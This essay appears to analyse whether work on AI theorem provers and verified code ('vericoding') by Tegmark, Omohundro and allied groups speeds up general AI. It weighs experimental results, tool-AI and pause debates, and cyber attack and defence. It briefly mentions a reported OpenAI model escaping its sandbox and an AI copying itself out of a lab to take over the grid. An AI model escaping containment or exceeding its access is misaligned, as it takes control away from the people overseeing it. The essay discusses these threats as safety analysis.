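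Using Lean to train a model to check proofs rather than write them had a larger effect. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had a model write each step of a proof in ordinary English and in Lean. Lean checked the formal steps, and a second model removed cases where only the syntax was wrong. This produced 10,634 English proofs with a verdict on every step and no human labelling. Training a small model on the English text and the verdicts raised the share of unfamiliar proofs it marked correctly at every step from 48.2% to 74.7%. Training the same model on a well-known set of human labels raised the share to 60.3%, while training the model to solve mathematics problems left the share at 48.3%.

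The trained model never saw Lean, so a formal checker had improved its informal reasoning. The improvement was uneven. On ProcessBench, another test of finding errors in mathematical solutions, Lean-based training raised the score only from 74.3 to 74.9, while human labels raised it to 83.0. Some of the labels were also doubtful, since an AI judge that audited a sample before the final clean-up found no error in 20 of the 47 proofs labelled incorrect. Still, this is the most direct support for the first route, because companies could use a reliable, low-cost judge of informal arguments to train general models on far more than formal proof.

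Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Let's Reason Formally* that formal training often biases models towards producing formal code, which makes them worse at answering ordinary questions. Their own system improved results on everyday mathematics problems, from 85.2% to 89.8% on one test, by running a general model and a specialised prover together, without transferring anything the prover had learned to the general model.

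Ma and colleagues trained a model to write verified programs in Dafny, and its success rate at writing them in Verus, which it had never practised, rose from 17.2% to 36.6%. The model had learned something that applied beyond Dafny, but the transfer was narrow because both tasks are verification. After training, it wrote verified Dafny programs almost as often as Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger general model that scored 97.6%. This counts somewhat against Soares's premise, since on short programs a modest model can become a good prover without becoming good at everything.

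Reasoning well is also different from acting autonomously, which means pursuing a goal through many steps in the world. ACPBench has models answer questions about plans but not carry them out. Ma and colleagues came closer to testing action. Their model ran and revised code for up to 20 turns, and in one version it also had to repair real software. The share of issues it fixed rose from 59.6% to 72.5%, but the reward in that version included passing the software's own tests, so the model was practising repairs as well as proofs. Without help from a second model trained to finish proofs, the share went from 62.4% to 68.8%, with no statistically clear trend. Whatever the model learned about acting probably came from long sessions with tools, which AI companies can provide without any proofs.

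None of these experiments trains a model on formal proof alone and then tests it on science, everyday programming and independent action. The first route is therefore plausible, with good evidence that training on formal proof improves informal mathematics and the judging of proofs, but weak evidence that it improves broader abilities.

### Benchmarks that become training sets

A benchmark for provers consists of problems with automatic checks, which reinforcement learning also needs, so a benchmark can easily become training material. Tegmark helped create DafnyBench as a test, and two years after its publication Ma and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley and Amazon's AWS AI Labs used most of it for training. *Re:Form* (2025) describes another project that used the Dafny verifier as a reward and took its measure of success from earlier benchmarks, including DafnyBench. The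 Beneficial AI Foundation's vericoding benchmark has about sixteen times as many tasks as DafnyBench.

Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 list of challenge problems includes fully automated theorem proving and a large database of correct programs with specifications and proofs. They also expected AI-generated examples to produce "massive training datasets". Their plan thus includes training provers on public data, which any laboratory can also use for its own purposes.

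Finished proofs may be the least useful material for training a model. When Ma and colleagues trained their model to imitate DafnyBench's own solutions, its success rate at writing verified programs fell from 66.1% to 53.2%. It learned far more from the specifications, the checker and its own mistakes. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues likewise took theorem statements from public Lean collections and had a model write new proofs. This is awkward for the foundation because the safety plan depends most on people writing good specifications, and each one can also serve as a training problem. Proof-tracking tools such as VeriLib provide much less training material.

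Yudkowsky argued in the 2021 discussion that AI researchers shorten the time left before AGI by publishing, and shorten it further with each step from announcing a result to explaining it, releasing the code and releasing the model. He was criticising the whole field. By his reasoning, an open benchmark does more harm than a private one, but a private one would be of little use to the many outside groups that would have to write verified software under the plan.

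### A plan that needs stronger AI

The third route is part of the plan itself rather than a side effect. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that the plan may need an AGI-level network to turn its own knowledge into code. In his 2025 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark presented this as an advantage. He said that cats can't code, while people can write down a modest fraction of what they know as programs. He conjectured that the fraction of its knowledge a network can extract this way grows with its intelligence, so systems close to superintelligence would be very good at it.

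The comparison between cats and people is weak evidence, because people who are very good at something often cannot explain how they do it. Even if stronger networks can extract a larger fraction of what they know, that might not be enough. If a network knows an amount *K* and can extract a fraction *f* of it, then (1 − *f*)*K* remains unextracted. For a network with *K* = 100 and *f* = 0.2, that is 80 units. For a stronger one with *K* = 1,000 and *f* = 0.6, it is 400, even though the fraction extracted has tripled. The verified code would be better than before, but there would also be stronger reasons to run the unverified network instead.

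If the conjecture is true, the method works best on the most dangerous networks, and somebody has to build and run those before anyone can extract anything. That gives people who believe in the plan a reason to want stronger AI. Tegmark doesn't conclude that anyone should hurry. In the same talk he criticised companies for racing to superintelligence and said people could get much of what they want from more controllable systems. But he also told his listeners that vericoding success rates would soon improve with their help, "making better AI systems".

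The plan could also increase demand for provers. Tegmark and Omohundro compare their hardware standard to drug licensing, under which companies pay for clinical trials because they cannot sell a drug without them. If companies could not run a powerful AI without a proof, they would spend heavily on provers. But the same rule would keep unproven systems off the hardware, so it might still slow AI down overall. The risk of speeding up AI is greatest if companies invest in provers expecting a rule that never takes effect.

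In 2024, after critics had called the plan unworkable, Omohundro wrote that he and his colleagues were not proposing "any new AI capabilities" beyond further development of theorem proving, verified software synthesis and autoformalization (AI translation of ordinary language into formal statements or proofs). This is a reasonable defence, because the plan does not depend on an unknown breakthrough and others were already improving all three abilities. It is also a concession, because the charge is about those same three abilities. Autoformalization may have the widest effects, since it allows proof checkers to be used on ordinary reasoning. In *VeriLogic*, the largest gain from any single component came from giving the model formal versions of the problems.

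### Which way the influence runs

So far, provers have gained more from general AI than they have visibly contributed to it. The foundation tested off-the-shelf models, and Tegmark credits the rise in DafnyBench scores to progress in language models. In Hendrycks and Woodside's terms, the scores moved along the trend, meaning they rose with general capabilities.

General models also learned to reason about mathematics before they could write it formally. *LEAP* (2026) compares the two skills on 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Working in ordinary language, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 55.2% of the basic problems and 17.6% of the advanced ones at the first attempt. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, working in Lean with 128 attempts at each problem, solved 20.0% and 3.3%. The obstacle was writing valid Lean, and training that removes it need not improve the underlying mathematics.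 *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) raises the question of whether formal proving is still worth pursuing, given how rigorous AI's informal proofs have become. In response, it uses the informal skill to support formal proving, by training a model to turn ordinary proofs into Lean outlines that a prover then fills in.

By late 2026, the large laboratories were producing research-level proofs and Lean versions of them. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues observe that AI systems now solve long-standing open problems. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and the proof was in Lean the next day. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof, with a Lean version, that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. These results show that laboratories did not have to wait for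 a safety project to build them a prover. They don't rule out that work on provers helped make the models more capable, because a laboratory may have trained its models on Lean proofs long before the models wrote these ones.

### What the foundation adds

The foundation has probably added very little to what AI laboratories can do now. Amazon's researchers used DafnyBench, but they got equally striking results from SWE-Proof, a set of tasks based on real software issues, where their model's success rate rose from 56.3% to 100%. Public collections of Lean theorems were also available. A laboratory without access to anything Tegmark's groups have published would have lost little more than some convenient problems. This estimate is inferred from the available substitutes rather than measured, and it applies only to the foundation's present work. It would not hold for a worldwide rule that made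 every AI company invest in provers.

The same reasoning reduces the credit the foundation can claim. If the laboratories would have built good provers anyway, its contribution to safety has to come from specifications, tools for managing proofs, and the choice of what to verify, which the laboratories would have neglected. If Signal Shot prompted DeepMind's work on Signal, for example, the foundation put an existing prover to use protecting people without making it any stronger.

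The foundation could check fairly cheaply how much its work improves AI in general. It could train one copy of an open model on vericoding tasks and another with random rewards, then test both on science questions, ordinary programming and tasks that require independent action. If the first copy did no better than the second on these tests, training on vericoding would look much less worrying, at least for models of that size.

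## How Tegmark, Omohundro and the foundation defend the work

Neither Tegmark, Omohundro nor the Beneficial AI Foundation seems to have answered the charge directly. Tegmark doesn't raise it in his slides launching Signal Shot. In a notice recruiting a scientist for the foundation, Helia describes the job as "turbocharging formal verification with AI tools". Helia wants applicants who worry that AGI is not many decades away, but doesn't discuss in the notice whether the job might bring AGI closer. Tegmark gave talks called *Provably Safe AI* in 2023 and 2025 and didn't mention the charge in either. The 21-entry topic list for the Future of Life Institute's two-hour podcast interview *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI* (2023) includes "Can AI do proofs for us?" and "Self-improving AI", but no entry names the charge.

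ARIA, a British government research agency, funds tools that let AI agents produce verified software. Its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* lists among its research questions how to make sure that "the resulting capabilities are beneficial, trustworthy and governable".

Omohundro came closest to answering the charge in 2024, when he remarked that the plan needs no new AI capabilities beyond better provers and related tools. A few weeks later OpenAI released o1, a general-purpose reasoning model, and Omohundro wrote that it might be the enabling event he had been waiting for. In the same comment he warned that its new abilities would also help with cyberattacks and social manipulation. He concluded that people should protect infrastructure sooner, but did not call for holding the abilities back.

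Anyone who wants the rest of the defence has to piece it together from replies to other objections, most of them Omohundro's.

### Ability without agency

In his January 2025 reply to Hatfield-Dodds, Omohundro argued that a prover might be safe, however able it is, if all it can do is solve the problems people give it. He said the danger comes from AI with its own goals and the freedom to act on them. A tool AI would take a formal statement of a problem and return a solution with a proof, and he claimed that it could solve any problem people want solved as well as an agent could.

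The Future of Life Institute (2025), which Tegmark chairs, built a similar idea into *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools*. The standards rate an AI by how many of three properties it has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has only intelligence, while OpenAI's o3 also has generality. An AI with all three counts as an AGI, and its maker would have to prove formally that people can control it, including that it will never resist being turned off.

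The scheme shows that the tool AI reply works only if provers gain intelligence without gaining autonomy. The best ones have probably gained both. The institute counts an AI as strongly autonomous if it can carry out tasks with many steps without much human oversight. DeepMind's agents produced millions of lines of proof about Signal in four weeks, which looks like strong autonomy even though people chose what to prove. The institute also defines "tool AI" loosely, as any AI that people can control with a degree of assurance suited to its risk. By that definition, even an AGI is a tool once somebody has proved it controllable, so calling an AI a tool no longer implies that it lacks agency.

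Hatfield-Dodds had argued that a tool AI would not stay a tool anyway. Someone asks it what a robot should do next, has it write the answer as commands, runs them, reports the result and asks again. A few lines of ordinary code can do all the asking, and the owner then has an agent even though the AI only answers questions.

Omohundro replied that his work is about this problem. The loop can run, but a gatekeeper between it and the robot rejects any command that lacks a proof of safety. That is a good answer for robots that have gatekeepers, but somebody who wants an unrestricted robot has no reason to install one. Omohundro admitted in the same reply that models small enough for a phone might soon be able to cause harm. Tool AI describes how careful people would use a strong prover, so it leaves the charge mostly unanswered, because the charge is mostly about what everybody else would do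 with one.

Critics also expect tools to lose in the market. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicitly written software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. The essayist Gwern goes further in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that agents will be both more intelligent and more profitable because they can act and learn how to learn. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another page accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that AIs tend to behave more like agents as companies train them to be more effective, and that companies want this because their customers do. A commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's project list thought it "near certain" that demanding a proof for every dangerous application would be cripplingly uncompetitive. Omohundro held that an AI that can't produce the proof shouldn't act in a dangerous setting. Both may be right, because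 a justified rule can still ruin the companies that follow it if their rivals don't.

Tegmark wants to bind the rivals by law. In his 2023 talk he said that AGI without provable safety bounds, or at least quantitative ones, should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without figures for its side effects. Some people who don't share his fears also support limiting what AI can access. Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, described a debate in which he and Tegmark disagreed about whether an OpenAI model's escape from its sandbox that summer was rogue AI or human error. They agreed that companies can't be left to regulate themselves and that an AI should have only the access its task requires. A law along these lines would answer the objection about competition. It would also mean that the law, rather than the prover's design, kept ability and agency separate.

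### Strong provers are coming anyway

Omohundro has often argued that nobody can choose whether this technology arrives. In 2024 he called the general approach "not optional". He wrote that if people don't design infrastructure with formal models, powerful AIs will, and people may have little influence over which properties that infrastructure guarantees. By January 2025 he was describing a race between using AI for capabilities and using it for safety. On this view, the foundation is choosing how to use provers that will exist anyway.

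The prediction has held up. In his 2025 essay *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro pointed to Harmonic and Axiom, two start-ups building AI for mathematics. Investors had valued Harmonic at $875 million, and Axiom was raising money at a valuation of $300 million. Theorem provers have since become far stronger, and the large laboratories had their own reasons to build them.

But even if strong provers are sure to arrive, a group's work can still affect when they do. Suppose fifty groups each bring strong provers forward by one week. Each can truthfully say that its own contribution was tiny and that provers were coming anyway, yet together they have cut the time available for preparation by almost a year. Inevitability would excuse a group completely only if its work didn't change the date at all, and in that case its work on provers would be pointless. A small acceleration can be justified by a larger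 benefit from the same work, so the defence still depends on what the group does for safety.

The inevitability argument does give safety researchers a good reason to leave the provers to others and work on the specifications and models that the provers will need. Goldhaber and Omohundro drew nearly this conclusion in *Provably Safe AI*. They recommended preparing for future AI tools over large efforts to build systems with the tools of 2024, since a job that took a software team a year might soon take an afternoon. None of their fourteen projects is to train a stronger prover. Most would produce things such as libraries of specifications, formal models of mechanical engineering, or secure hardware, and the charge of speeding up AI capabilities hardly applies to that kind of work.

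They did not always keep to this division. The hopeful scenario in the same document begins with groups that care about provable safety fine-tuning an openly available model, Llama 4, into a powerful generator of verified software and hardware, which then "spreads widely". In that scenario, those groups would build the prover themselves and give it to everyone.

Tegmark has to be more careful with this argument than Omohundro does. In its standards document, the Future of Life Institute denies that AGI is inevitable and cites human cloning and biological weapons as dangerous technologies that people have successfully banned. One can consistently hold that strong provers are inevitable and AGI is not, but only if a strong prover falls well short of AGI. If Soares is right that the two are very close, one can't hold both views.

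### Attackers, defenders and the events of 2026

If provers favour defence, that would be a much better reply, because even a widely shared prover would then be good for safety. One way to examine this claim is to compare what attackers and defenders each have to search for.

An attacker needs only one attack that works against an existing system. A prover helps by ruling out whole sets of attacks at once. Suppose a program accepts 40-bit messages, and one of the 1.1 trillion possible messages makes it crash. If the attacker can prove that no message beginning with 0 causes the crash, that rules out half of the messages. Twenty such proofs, each halving the number left, leave about a million messages, few enough to try one by one.

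The defender has a harder problem. Write *B*(*d*, *a*) for "attack *a* succeeds against design *d*". The two sides need the following:

- Attacker, for a given *d*: find an *a* such that *B*(*d*, *a*).
- Defender: find a *d* such that, for every *a*, not *B*(*d*, *a*).

The defender has to search over designs as well as attacks. With a thousand candidate designs and no insight, the defender might have to work out for each one whether any attack succeeds. But defenders can generalise from each result and reuse what they have proved. If one design fails because it relies on the sender to state the length of a message correctly, the defender can discard every design that does the same. Once somebody has proved a message reader secure, thousands of products can use it, provided each meets the conditions the proof assumes. Omohundro has made a similar point about chips, noting that engineers can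 combine proven designs, and their proofs, into proven designs for bigger systems. An attacker who finds a flaw, by contrast, can use it only until the owner repairs the system.

This is a good argument about the long-term outcome if people replace their systems. It is less reassuring about the period before they do, because attackers can immediately use a prover against software that nobody designed to be provable. In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro cited a review of AI and cybersecurity whose authors expect AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, though they think coordinated effort could reverse this. The essay also reports that AI agents had found 15 previously unknown flaws in current versions of large software projects, while AI-written verified code was not yet good enough to affect the software industry.

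Attackers did gain in 2026. CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in such hacks since September. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). It had received fewer than 200 a month in the spring, so the daily rate had risen roughly eightfold. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

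None of this shows that theorem provers helped the attackers. The British agency said the attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or resold access to better ones, that their methods were not new, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of the attacks it had seen. That last point is awkward for both sides, because if organisations don't install the protections they already have, better provers are neither the main cause of the problem nor a quick cure for it.

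Defenders also had successes. DeepMind verified Signal's core code, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme is building an open-source toolkit for verifying critical systems. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations its model Claude Mythos Preview to help them secure their software, but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. Defenders got a head start because Anthropic controlled who had access. An openly released prover would not give them that advantage.

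The clearest case of the same ability serving both attack and defence comes from cryptography. *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, December 2026) described four papers of results by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. One contains a new attack, the other three support the security of some lattice systems, and Lean checked the proofs. A panel of cryptographers found that the attack does not break ML-KEM. Researchers had verified SymCrypt's implementation of that scheme. If the attack had broken it, their proofs that the code computes ML-KEM correctly would still have been valid, but the encryption would have been insecure. Omohundro acknowledged this kind of risk in 2024, writing that cryptographers add unproven assumptions to their axioms and that a false one can undo every guarantee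 that depends on it.

How soon the defensive advantage arrives depends largely on how fast people replace old systems. Atlas Computing, an organisation that promotes AI-assisted verification, predicts that AI could make verification widespread in years instead of decades and shift cyber risks strongly in favour of defence. A commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's list thought most of the plan would need at least a five-to-ten-year Manhattan Project, even with AI's help. Omohundro answered that AI would do most of the work. The commenter accepted this but said the bottleneck would be changing people's habits and rebuilding physical infrastructure. Omohundro agreed that the human response was "the great unknown", and suspected that large changes would not come until AI had caused disasters. If so, attackers will have had the new tools for some time before most defenders begin making these changes.

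A more modest version of the defence avoids part of this difficulty because it doesn't require anyone to rebuild everything first. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* (2025), a post by an advocate of verification, treats proof as one layer of protection among several. Better protection of the power grid, even if incomplete, would make it harder for an AI that had copied itself out of a laboratory to take over. Omohundro reportedly prefers the more ambitious course of closing the gap between specifications and the physical world.

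### Limits on AI itself

Proofs might also slow AI down. The scenario in *Provably Safe AI* ends with graphics chips that run only "constrained models" and with hardware-enforced treaties. In the discussion below it, Omohundro imagined a world with absolute limits on total computing power, AI agency and uncontrolled self-improvement. If work on provers led to such limits, the resulting delay to dangerous AI might be far greater than any speed-up the work had caused.

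The problem is that better provers arrive before the chips do. Even when factories are making compliant chips, people will have to retire or control the ones they already own. Suppose that compliant chips take over in ten years and that AI, at its present pace, would become uncontrollable in 10.2 years, so the chips arrive in time. If better provers make AI progress 5% faster, AI becomes uncontrollable after about 9.7 years, before the chips take over. These numbers are invented, but they show that a small acceleration can matter a great deal when the two dates are close. If the dates are many years apart, the same acceleration makes little difference to whether the chips arrive in time.

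The limits also differ in how much proving ability they require. DeepMind's work on Signal suggests that AI can already verify fairly complex code down to machine instructions. A simple rule, such as stopping any chip that receives no valid token from a regulator, is therefore probably held up by politics and a lack of secure hardware, not by the need for a stronger prover. A rule that a chip may run only safe models would require far more capable provers, as well as a specification of "safe". The simpler limits therefore justify work on hardware now, but give little reason to improve provers further.

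Some limits on AI do not require proofs. The Future of Life Institute's standards would prohibit training any model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations until countries agree to lift the cap. Governments could begin to enforce that by registering and inspecting large data centres, long before anyone builds a chip that checks proofs. Omohundro has pointed out that all such measures are much easier to apply if powerful AI needs enormous data centres than if it runs on a phone.

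### Whether to pause

The years before the hardware exists would be less dangerous if AI companies slowed down, but the two men differ over a slowdown. Tegmark helped start the March 2023 letter calling for a pause and has campaigned ever since. In his 2025 talk, *Provably Safe AI*, he said that people were closer to working out how to build superintelligence than how to control it. Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, reported that he was in Washington that September asking for an "FDA for AI", a regulator modelled on the American agency that approves drugs.

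Omohundro also signed the 2023 letter and has written that a pause would be great if it were possible. But he doesn't think the letter slowed anything, and he and Goldhaber called a pause unstable because China or another country could accelerate while the United States paused. He thinks a pause would at best provide a short extension, which would have lasting value only if people used it to develop provable safety.

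One reader objected that a pause can help without being stable, because even if only the United States stopped, fewer people would be working on AI that might kill everyone. The Future of Life Institute rejects the worry about China on different grounds. It argues that uncontrollable AGI threatens the country that builds it more than any rival does, so any lead would be very short-lived. This argument would deter a government that believed it, but one that expected to keep control of its AGI would still have a reason to race.

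Another commenter, who had worked in cryptography, asked how Omohundro's programme could be an alternative to pausing. Omohundro had proposed formalising voting methods and prediction markets so that people could trust future institutions to follow their own rules. The commenter thought this feasible but far too modest, since it would do nothing about AI-designed biological weapons. Omohundro answered that only the initial stage was so modest. He wrote that this work had to come first because people cannot have social contracts that everyone trusts without unbreakable hardware running provably correct software.

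That explains the order of the work, but it also means the commenter is right about the near term. Until the later stages exist, the programme doesn't protect people from the dangers that a pause is meant to postpone. Omohundro's doubts about pausing also make the charge more serious for him than for Tegmark. If Tegmark gets the laws he wants, companies will have less freedom to turn better provers into unrestricted AGI. Omohundro expects the race to continue, and in that case companies will be free to use each improvement in provers before the hardware meant to contain the results is built.
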